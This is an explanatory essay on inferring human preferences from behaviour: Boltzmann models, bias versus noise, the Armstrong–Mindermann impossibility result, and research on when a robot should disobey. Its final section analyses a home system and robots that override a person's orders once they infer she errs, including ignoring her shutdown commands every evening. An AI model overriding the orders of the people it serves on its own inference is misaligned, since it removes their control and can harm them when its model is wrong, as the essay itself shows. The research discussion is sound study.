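# Should an AI that learns human preferences correct human irrationality?

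## How preference-learning systems model a person

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want, using what they do, say or choose, so that machines can act on it. Most of its methods model a person as having goals and pursuing them imperfectly. If such a system has worked out what you want and has recorded that you often fail to get it, should it do anything about those failures?

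The question arises from a common plan for building helpful machines, which Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes. The machine observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, then tries to make the world better by the standard of those preferences. That world includes the user's own habits. Such a system is a *value learner*, an AI that infers a person's reward function from evidence and acts to maximise it.

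### Policies, rewards and planners

A woman stays up late on 73 evenings in 100 and goes to bed early on the other 27. Those frequencies are part of her *policy*, which is what she does, or how likely she is to do it, in every situation she might face. An observer with enough patience could record the whole policy. Her *reward function* is a numerical score for situations and actions that is taken to represent what she wants, and nobody can observe it.

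In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for the procedure, with all its errors, that turns a person's reward function into their policy. They write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the woman's good sense as well as her forgetfulness, her false beliefs and her tendency to watch one more episode. A *decomposition* of her policy is any pair (p, R) that reproduces it.

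*Regret* is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best available one. In symbols,

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the total reward, as scored by R, that someone can expect from situation s onwards under policy π, and V\*(s) is the same quantity under the best policy for R. This has nothing to do with feeling sorry. It is also always relative to a reward function, so the same early night can carry a large regret under one R and none at all under another.

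### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a program searches for a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour was optimal. Even with that assumption, they found that many reward functions fit any given policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every policy, because all policies then score equally well.

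According to Armstrong and Mindermann, designers usually want a system to infer a person's preferences rather than copy the person because they want it to outperform people or to cope with environments where it has no examples to copy. *What is narrow value learning?* calls the full version of this aim "ambitious value learning", in which a system finds people's latent values and uses them to judge new situations, with the goal of superhuman performance. A system could not aim to outperform people if it assumed they were already flawless.

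A learner that assumed the woman chooses optimally would also have trouble explaining her choices. A perfect optimiser mixes between two options only when it values them equally. From 73 late nights and 27 early ones, the learner would have to infer either that she is indifferent or that the evenings differ in some way missing from its data. A preference learner therefore needs a model of human error. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explained that people do not pursue their goals optimally, and that programmers cannot code in the exact way they fall short because nobody knows it.

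In practice, researchers choose a plausible model of how people turn preferences into actions, then invert it to infer the preferences from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning algorithms in general this way, with a behavioural model that maps rewards to policies. If the model is wrong about the errors people make, the algorithm will be wrong about what they want.

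In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early large application of the method, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The records covered more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They assumed that each driver was trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and they estimated one shared set of weights for features such as road type and turns. Because drivers don't always take the best route, the model gave better routes a higher probability instead of assuming drivers would always choose them. On trips held back for testing, the route the model rated most likely overlapped with the driver's actual route for about 79% of the distance, against 72% for a rule that simply picked the fastest route. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, and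 they would be the same if some of the weights reflected the drivers' bad habits instead of their aims.

### The Boltzmann model and β

The planner that researchers assume most often is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. In the form that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it, the probability of a choice depends on its expected value to the person:

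P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

To use the formula, compute exp(β × value) for every option and divide each result by the total. Better options come out exponentially more likely. The parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice, and it runs from 0 to infinity. At β = 0 the values drop out and the person picks at random. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option. With only two options, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value. For a gap of 1, that gives:

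| β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% |
| infinity | 100% |

In this model, how often a person chooses wrongly depends as much on the difference in value between the options as on β, and people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. At β = 1, a person picks the worse of two options about 48% of the time when their values differ by 0.1, and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

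*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for this shape. It considers a person who accepts falling short of the best reward by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing further about how the person chooses, is the Boltzmann model, and β falls as the accepted shortfall grows. This argument supports assuming the model when we know little else, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

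Here β always multiplies, so a higher β means fewer errors. Some papers write α for the same quantity, and some divide by β instead. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides, so its fully rational person has β near 0 and its random one has β near infinity. Its experiments use β = 2, which corresponds to 0.5 in the table above.

### The evenings, on a first reading

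The woman who stays up late does so on 73 nights in 100. With β = 1, a common default, the model gives her a probability of e / (1 + e) = 0.731 of staying up if doing so is worth 1 more to her than going to bed. Her behaviour therefore implies a difference of about 1. The probability depends only on this difference, so scores of 1 and 0 fit her behaviour exactly as well as scores of 0.4 and −0.6.

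On this reading, she wants to stay up, and the 27 early nights are errors. Each one reduces her reward by 1 unit, so her regret is 27 units over 100 evenings.

The unit of measurement depends on the choice of β. With β = 2, the same behaviour implies a gap of only 0.5, and the regret over 100 evenings falls to 13.5. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, not each value separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable unless researchers already know a reward function to calibrate against. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues obtained one by telling people what to aim for, then measured how well they did. That works for steering a simulated robot, but it is harder to see how anyone could give the woman a known reward function for her own evenings.

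The conclusion that the early nights are the errors is more robust. It holds for every β above 0, because in all of those models a person picks the better of two options more often than the worse one. But the conclusion depends on that assumption, and other planners fit her behaviour equally well without it.

### The same model behind today's language models

Developers also use the Boltzmann model when they train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to score responses in a way that accounts for these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the standard assumption that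 the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. With β = 1 it is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so its raw score is not an absolute measure of how much anyone values a response. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting reward gap is about 1, and the model treats the other 27 judgements as noise. Those judgements may instead reflect real differences in preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that two reasonable annotators can disagree, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning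 For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

### Noise and bias

In the Boltzmann model, every error is *noise*, a random mistake that doesn't consistently favor any option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects the Bradley–Terry formula to a particular random distribution. The formula describes someone who misjudges each option by a random amount and then chooses whichever looks best. These errors average out, so over enough choices, the option the person values more is also the one they choose more often.

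A *bias* is a systematic departure from maximising the reward function, and observing more behaviour doesn't correct for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that models all departures as random noise will infer, with growing confidence, that this person wants to smoke, even though it may predict their smoking very well.

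The bias they study most closely is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to mark down delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. If a reward d days away keeps 1/(1 + d) of its value, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the person prefers the $110. But when the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

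Evans and colleagues simulated a time-inconsistent diner who walks through a small grid of streets and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation at close range, gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. It favours the café only slightly, though more strongly if the modeller starts out thinking heavy noise less likely. Still, this inference goes against most of the observed choices, which a model with only Boltzmann noise could never do in a simple choice between two options.

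The evidence is mixed on how much harm it does to treat bias as noise. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a person is rational can be worse than making no inference at all, and that a correct model of someone's irrationality yields extra information about their reward. Ghosal and colleagues, however, simulated people with several biases, such as short-sightedness, and found that a Boltzmann model still helped as long as they fitted β to data. The dangerous error was setting β too high, because the learner then gives too much weight to each mistaken choice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds it safer to underestimate β slightly, and notes that most current methods of its family still require the designer to set β. Lowering β limits the damage by making the learner's inferences less certain, but in a repeated choice between the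 same two options, it cannot change which option the learner infers the person prefers.

Horter and colleagues try to treat the two kinds of error differently within RLHF. A language model estimates how likely it is that each human comparison reflects a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β for the suspect comparisons so that they count for less in training. The researchers tested this on preference data they had constructed so that the biased answer was preferred in three-quarters of comparisons. The resulting models picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained the standard way. The method explicitly assumes that people have true preferences that bias can obscure. It was also tested on questions with known correct answers. In the Linda problem, for example, most people judge that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which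 is wrong according to probability theory. There is no comparable standard for judging which of a person's choices about how to spend an evening were mistakes.

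## Telling a mistake from a preference

Under a plain Boltzmann model, the woman who stays up on 73 evenings in 100 seems to want to stay up but sometimes goes to bed early by mistake. We call this the slip reading. At least two other accounts predict the same 73 late nights, but they differ on which evenings, if any, were mistakes.

### Two more readings of the evenings

Suppose that staying up gives her 2 units of enjoyment now but takes away 3 tomorrow, when she is tired, and that an early night scores 0. Suppose also that late in the evening she counts tomorrow at only a third of its worth. Staying up then feels worth 2 − 1 = 1, but its value to her is 2 − 3 = −1. If she chooses by how it feels, with β = 1, the Boltzmann formula again gives a 73% chance that she stays up. On this temptation reading, the late nights are the errors. Each one leaves her 1 unit worse off than an early night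 would, so her regret over 100 evenings is 73, and an AI that corrected her completely would make sure she never stayed up.

Or perhaps she likes a mixture. Late evenings are fun, too many of them wear her out, and about three in four suits her best. On this variety reading, her reward function scores the whole run of evenings instead of each one separately, and it peaks at the mix she already has. There is nothing to correct. (If she were keeping count, her late nights would be more evenly spaced than chance would make them, so a full diary might contain some evidence of this. The frequency alone contains none.)

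| Reading | What she wants | Her errors | Regret over 100 evenings | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | to stay up | 27 early nights | 27 | always stay up |
| Temptation | to go to bed early | 73 late nights | 73 | never stay up |
| Variety | a mix of evenings | none | 0 | no change |

An AI that acts on the wrong reading does harm. If the slip reading is true and the AI gets her to bed early every night, she loses the 73 units her late nights gave her. If the temptation reading is true and the AI keeps her up every night, her total falls from −73 to −100. An AI that thought the two readings equally likely would expect to gain nothing by pushing her in either direction, because the possible benefit of each push equals its possible harm.

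The temptation reading also depends on the judgement that tomorrow's tiredness deserves full weight, because only then is counting it at a third an error. If she simply cares less about tomorrow, the discount belongs in her reward function, a late night is worth 1 to her, and the slip reading is correct.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is completely general. They imagine an AI that knows how the environment works and knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Watching the person would teach it nothing more, but it would still have to decompose the policy into a planner and a reward function.

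They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To see this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, the claim that the woman's only desire is to own as many teapots as possible fits her behaviour perfectly if it is combined with a planner that ignores teapots and produces 73 late nights in 100.

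This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result showing that no learning method can succeed without some assumption about the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward or adding a constant leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged, so not knowing the scale does little harm. An observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. But if the person may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments may not help, because a suitable planner can account for whatever the person does in them.

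Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the possible damage, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why in the example of the woman's evenings, suppose an AI arranges for her to stay up late on a share q of 100 nights. If a late night is worth 1 more than an early one, the regret is 100 × (1 − q). If an early night is worth 1 more, it is 100 × q. The two add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The same argument works for any reward function R, because regret under R and regret under −R add up to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies for R. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that applying the theorem to preferences had taken little work, and saw their result about simplicity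 as the real contribution.

They compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. It also has a probabilistic form. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last factor is how plausible each planner was to begin with. The observer has to assume this, because behaviour alone cannot establish it. Such an assumption about what a person wants, or what counts as their error, is called a *normative assumption*. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

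### Why simplicity does not settle it

The teapot story is absurd, but choosing the simplest pair that fits, as Occam's razor suggests, does not reliably rule out absurd explanations, even though a preference for simplicity gets around many other no-free-lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are very short to write down once the policy is available but that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

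| Pair | What it implies about the woman | What an AI maximising the reward would aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She wants nothing and acts as she does regardless | Nothing in particular, since every outcome scores 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | Every choice she makes is exactly right | Keeping her behaviour as it is |
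| Anti-greedy planner, reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else | Every choice she makes is exactly wrong | Getting her to do anything else |

The greedy planner takes the action that scores highest at that moment, and the anti-greedy planner takes the one that scores lowest. The formal results cover policies without randomness, but a pseudo-random rule can imitate random choice, so the evenings fit the setup. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to take the form "humans are fully rational", meaning that every decision in a person's life was the best they could have made.

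A fourth construction starts from a sensible pair (p, R) and negates both parts. The planner −p flips the sign of any reward function it receives and then applies p. Given −R, it therefore produces p(R), the original policy. So (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R), and its program is only slightly longer.

The Boltzmann model also allows this pair. The woman's 73% fits a β of −1 with a gap of −1 just as well as a β of 1 with a gap of 1. A negative β describes someone who reliably favours the worse option. Restricting β to positive numbers is therefore a normative assumption, though one few people would dispute.

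The degenerate pairs are bound to be simple because they can be built from any pair that fits the behaviour. In the shortest program for such a pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair. How much longer depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which these steps add at most a small constant c. Someone could defeat the argument by inventing a language in which the right answer is a single symbol, but that would build the answer into the language.

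They leave the size of the constant c to intuition. A reviewer of an earlier version objected that if c is large, enormously many pairs count as "among the simplest", and being one of them means little. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. If running time is counted as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still among the simplest, and so are the two greedy pairs if a planner can read the reward function's code. Banning the three pairs by name isn't enough either, because one could divide all situations into two groups, use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other, and get a new pair that is nearly as simple and just as useless.

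Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that, given a suitable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c, in complexity, of the simplest pair that fits, and the sign-flipped pair is within c of the pair it came from. They only conjecture that a sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The conjecture has to be informal because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

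They give three arguments for it:

- A sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full decomposition would have to include the size of each such effect.
- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and even a single person's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A decomposition would therefore also carry information about whoever made it.
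- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a sensible pair could be complicated too and still be the shortest way to generate it. The long search is not strong evidence either, since physicists have not finished their work and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics. If the conjecture is false, the simplest pair might be a sensible one. But it would be simpler than the degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped pair by at most c, so an AI that relied on simplicity would have only a slim reason to prefer what a person wants to its exact opposite.

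Two reward functions that predict the same human behaviour can lead an AI that maximises them to do very different things. In physics, a tie between theories that make the same predictions does no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations predict it will go. No observation could separate the two theories, and an engineer could use either. For reward functions, a commenter on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every day. An AI might decide that he would prefer not to, and help him stop. Or it might decide that he is making a mistake by not trying heroin, since after trying it he would behave like someone who wants it.

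### Building in the known biases

Psychologists have catalogued many ways people go wrong, so researchers can write some of them into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their program infers a person's preferences, beliefs, noise level and discount rate together, along with whether the person foresees their own weakness. A *naive* diner sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* diner knows this would happen and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

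Detours like this are better evidence than a count of choices. If the woman locked her laptop in the car before dinner, the temptation reading would be much more plausible, because people don't usually go to such trouble to stop themselves from doing what they want. The theorem still applies, because she might enjoy walking to the car, and calling that unlikely requires an assumption about people.

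To check their model, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated route, after two earlier trips that suggested the diner liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 50 people saw the same two doughnut trips and one café trip as the model, and 54% concluded that the diner preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so 54% is not clearly a majority, but we would expect a much lower figure if people assumed that the diner likes best whatever they choose most often.

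This test measures whether the model agrees with human judges, so it checks that the model has roughly the same normative assumptions as they do. It would not reveal an error that everyone shares. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority for later work.

Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. The student underestimated the work, a well-documented bias called the planning fallacy. A system that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

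### What a right or wrong model does

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan studied how much it matters whether the model of a person's bias is correct. They simulated people whose reward functions they had chosen, because nobody knows real people's true reward functions, and any attempt to find them out would already need a theory of those people's biases.

They started from the standard method for perfect planning, which values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, then picks the action with the highest value. They altered one part of this calculation at a time to simulate people who were irrational in different ways. Some simulated people chose partly at random, some exaggerated the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events, some gave losses more weight than gains, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Most of the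 tests used 20 small, randomly generated worlds, each with 10 situations, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. A learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. The researchers scored the learner by how much probability it gave to the true one.

When the person had some other bias, a Boltzmann learner could score worse than one that had observed nothing. For example, in a small grid with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away, a short-sighted person walks to the nearby reward because they never consider the distant one. The Boltzmann learner assumes they considered both, and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

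Chan, Critch and Dragan fixed β at 10, a high value, so their result does not contradict the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that a Boltzmann model still helps when researchers fit β to the data. In many cases, the learner did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption even when it was given the type of bias without its strength, or when its model used the wrong form of short-sightedness.

When the learner had the correct model of the person, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Every bias except the one about losses and gains improved the inference at some strength. One test used a driving simulation with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so the learner stayed almost as uncertain as before. Drivers who planned 3 steps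 ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. Watching them narrowed the learner's choice from four reward functions to roughly two.

An observer can infer a reward function from behaviour only to the extent that different reward functions would lead to different behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some environments an observer can learn everything about the reward function from a person with a suitable irrationality but nothing from a perfectly rational one. Boltzmann noise can have this effect. A perfectly rational person who preferred late nights would stay up on all 100 evenings whether the difference in value between a late and an early night was 0.1 or 10. An observer who knows that β is 1 can calculate from the woman's 27 early nights that the difference for her is 1.

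That condition is hard to meet outside a simulation. In this one, the researchers could give the learner the correct model because they had written the biases themselves.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. They represented it with a neural network that maps a description of the environment and a reward function to a policy, and trained it on simulated behaviour. They knew about the impossibility result and looked for the weakest assumptions that would get around it.

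They started by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that make up a new rule for every occasion, but not the sign-flipped pair, since a person can consistently act against their own preferences. In the interview with Filan, Shah added that he could not formally define "the same way". In practice, they used a single neural network for all the tasks and relied on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules.

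The researchers therefore needed a further assumption, and they tried two. In the first, the system knows the person's reward function for some tasks, learns the person's biases from those tasks, and applies what it learned to the rest. In the second, the system assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the researchers first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

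They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were optimal and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, each with and without random noise. Each method's score was the share of the achievable reward that an AI would collect if it planned perfectly for the reward function it had inferred.

| What the learner assumes | Average share of the achievable reward |
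|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Consistent planning, with rewards known for some tasks | 90% |
| Consistent planning, starting close to optimal | 86% |
| Consistent planning and nothing else | 3% |

The last row gives an experimental example of the theorem. Without an assumption that ties the planner to the person's success, the network inferred nearly worthless rewards, so it learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. It still predicted actions better than the network that had started close to optimal. When the researchers moved the walls and asked what an optimal demonstrator would do next, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the other network.

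Shah and colleagues were cautious about the method's practical value, because a neural network plans only approximately. For demonstrators with no random noise, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour collected 88% to 99% of the achievable reward, even though most of them were biased. The learned planner, given some known rewards, collected 81% to 92%. The exact planner did far worse with several of the noisy demonstrators, but for the rest, approximate planning lost more reward than learning the bias gained. Better networks could reduce this loss, but they would need the same assumptions.

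The assumption of near-optimality largely determines how a system interprets her evenings. Her regret is 0 on the variety reading, 27 on the slip reading and 73 on the temptation reading, so a system that assumes she is doing fairly well will tend to reject the temptation reading.

Known rewards would be a firmer basis if anyone could obtain them. Filan suggested using lottery tickets as a scale for measuring the value of other things, because someone who wants a ticket at all should value two exactly twice as much as one. But placing a late night on that scale would require asking the woman how many tickets she would give up for it, and her answer at eleven at night would come from the same planner that is in question.

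### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns policies, which describe what people do but not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

Perhaps she wants Bob's money and expects to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call.

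Suppose an observer could read Alice's decision procedure as a computer program. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Alice is trying to win if she runs the first program and trying to lose if she runs the second, even though both produce the same action here. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* develops examples in which algorithms with the same outputs have different goals.

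*Figuring out what Alice wants* acknowledges the objection that the uncertainty in the poker example can be resolved. Someone who knew Alice could, for instance, watch what she does when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work between people, but they say it works because an ordinary observer already makes many normative assumptions.

Internal evidence can rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot. The teapot story, for example, would be hard to defend if nothing in the woman's brain had anything to do with teapots. But it is hard to know what the parts of a brain represent. The argument from the poker programs works only if variables with names such as "chance of winning" mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no such names. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could partly make up for this,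 since they show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts and images.

Suppose a brain scan showed a strong pull towards another episode and a weaker representation of tomorrow's tiredness. The observer would know more about how she decides, but would still have to choose whether to treat the weaker signal as a fault in her planning or as a sign that tomorrow matters little to her.

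### Treating biases as sensible shortcuts

*Resource rationality* is the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. Thinking uses up both, so a person who takes this into account will often rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail. On this view, many biases result from a sensible way of deciding. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea as a possible basis for judging which planners are likely. It would make the indifferent planner and the sign-flipped planner very implausible, because neither is a good use of anyone's effort.

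This approach can change whether the woman's evening habit counts as irrational. On the temptation reading, she loses an average of 0.73 units per evening through the habit. If properly working out the consequences of a late night would take more than 0.73 units of effort every time, she does better to keep her rough rule. In that case she isn't irrational, although an AI that did the thinking for her, without any effort from her, could still leave her better off. The argument is weaker if every evening is alike, since she could work out the answer once and remember it.

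Armstrong and Mindermann say that turning the idea into a working method seems extremely difficult. They add that, to explain today's biases, it may have to treat them as good solutions for the environments in which people evolved. That would assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they regard as plainly false. Applying the idea to one person is also circular, because whether a shortcut is worth its occasional failures depends on how bad those failures are, and that depends on the reward function the observer is trying to find.

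## Disobeying an order for the person's own good

An AI that has inferred what someone wants can act on the inference by disobeying that person, without changing them. Suppose the woman who stays up late has a home system that runs her lights and television. Each evening she tells it either to play another episode or to shut everything down, and on 73 evenings in 100 she asks for another episode. On the slip reading, her 27 orders to shut everything down are mistakes, and a system built to maximise her reward would ignore them.

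Few people would want a machine that obeys every order. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that a machine that always does as it is told may be unsafe, but that people should not accept every refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

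### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

Milli and colleagues model a person supervising a robot. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses which action to carry out. Both are working towards the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights. The robot has to infer them from the orders, some of which may be wrong. In most of the analysis the steps are independent, so what the robot does now doesn't affect what it can do later.

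They define two quantities:

- *Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the order.
- The *autonomy advantage* is the expected reward of what the robot does, minus the expected reward of what the person ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because the two actions are the same. Any positive advantage requires some disobedience.

The optimal robot averages the weights it still considers possible, given the orders so far, and takes the action that is best for that average. It never expects to do worse than a blindly obedient robot, because it can always obey. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational, meaning that the person always gives the best order for their reward function.

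The first half of the proof assumes that the person always orders the best action and that the robot knows this. Every reward function that is still possible then makes the latest order the best action, so the robot should obey no matter which one is true. The second half assumes that the optimal robot always obeys, so its advantage stays at zero. With enough orders, its estimate settles on the true weights, provided it gave them some probability at the start. Its advantage therefore approaches the most that anyone could gain by replacing the person's orders with the best ones. Since the advantage stays at zero, that gain must also be zero, so the person's orders were already the best ones.

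The robot also needs the right model of the person. If it wrongly assumed that a perfectly rational person was error-prone, it could disobey correct orders.

A robot whose estimate of the person's preferences converges on the truth eventually follows only optimal orders. Its long-run gain equals the reward that obeying the person's mistaken orders would have lost, so the gain grows as the person becomes less rational. But a less rational person's orders contain less information, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

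The home system can illustrate both effects. Suppose another episode is worth 1 more to the woman than an early night. The system has the correct value of β, and at first it assigns equal probability to another episode being worth 1 more or 1 less.

| β | Share of her orders that are mistakes | Long-run gain from disobedience, per 100 evenings | Average number of orders before the system is at least 95% sure |
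|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 38 | 22 |
| 1 | 27% | 27 | 6 |
| 2 | 12% | 12 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 1 |
| infinity | 0% | 0 | 1 |

At β = 0, half her orders would be mistakes, but they would be pure chance and the system could never learn which half. For any β above 0, the system will in time play another episode every night, whatever she says. It earns the gain again each evening because it leaves her habit of giving wrong orders in place. (An AI that got rid of the habit would be changing her, which is a different kind of correction.)

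The 27 units are a gain only if the slip reading is right. If the temptation reading is right, the system has learned to ignore her only good orders, and its autonomy advantage is −0.27 per evening. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the robot has the right model of how the person errs.

### Robots with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot chose from 10 actions at each step, each with 10 features. They drew the features and the person's weights at random and set β to 0.5, in the convention used here. With these settings, the best action beats the second best by about 1.7 on average, and at that gap the simulated person orders the best action a little over twice as often as the second best.

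The robot used a *maximum likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that would have made the observed orders most probable. It collected more reward than a blindly obedient robot, and this advantage rose to the maximum possible as it learned. Meanwhile, its obedience fell until it followed only optimal orders. When the researchers made the person more irrational, the advantage converged to a higher value but took longer to do so.

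The maximum likelihood robot is not quite optimal, but Milli and colleagues found reasons to prefer it. It will follow a noisily rational person's first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. A wrong value of β also doesn't change which action it chooses, because the error only multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor. In the optimal robot, the error changes how much weight it gives the orders relative to its starting beliefs, which can change what it does.

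A wrong set of features does more damage. A robot given extra features that the person did not care about was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still reached the maximum advantage in the end. A robot that lacked features the person did care about disobeyed too much, because it could only treat orders that served those features as mistakes. Its advantage could fall below zero, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

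In one case the robot can never follow a particular order. Suppose it describes actions by two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights on the two features add up to a positive number, the third action is best, and if they add up to a negative number, the first is best. The middle action can tie with the others but never beat them, so the robot will treat an order to take it as an error, however many times the person repeats the order.

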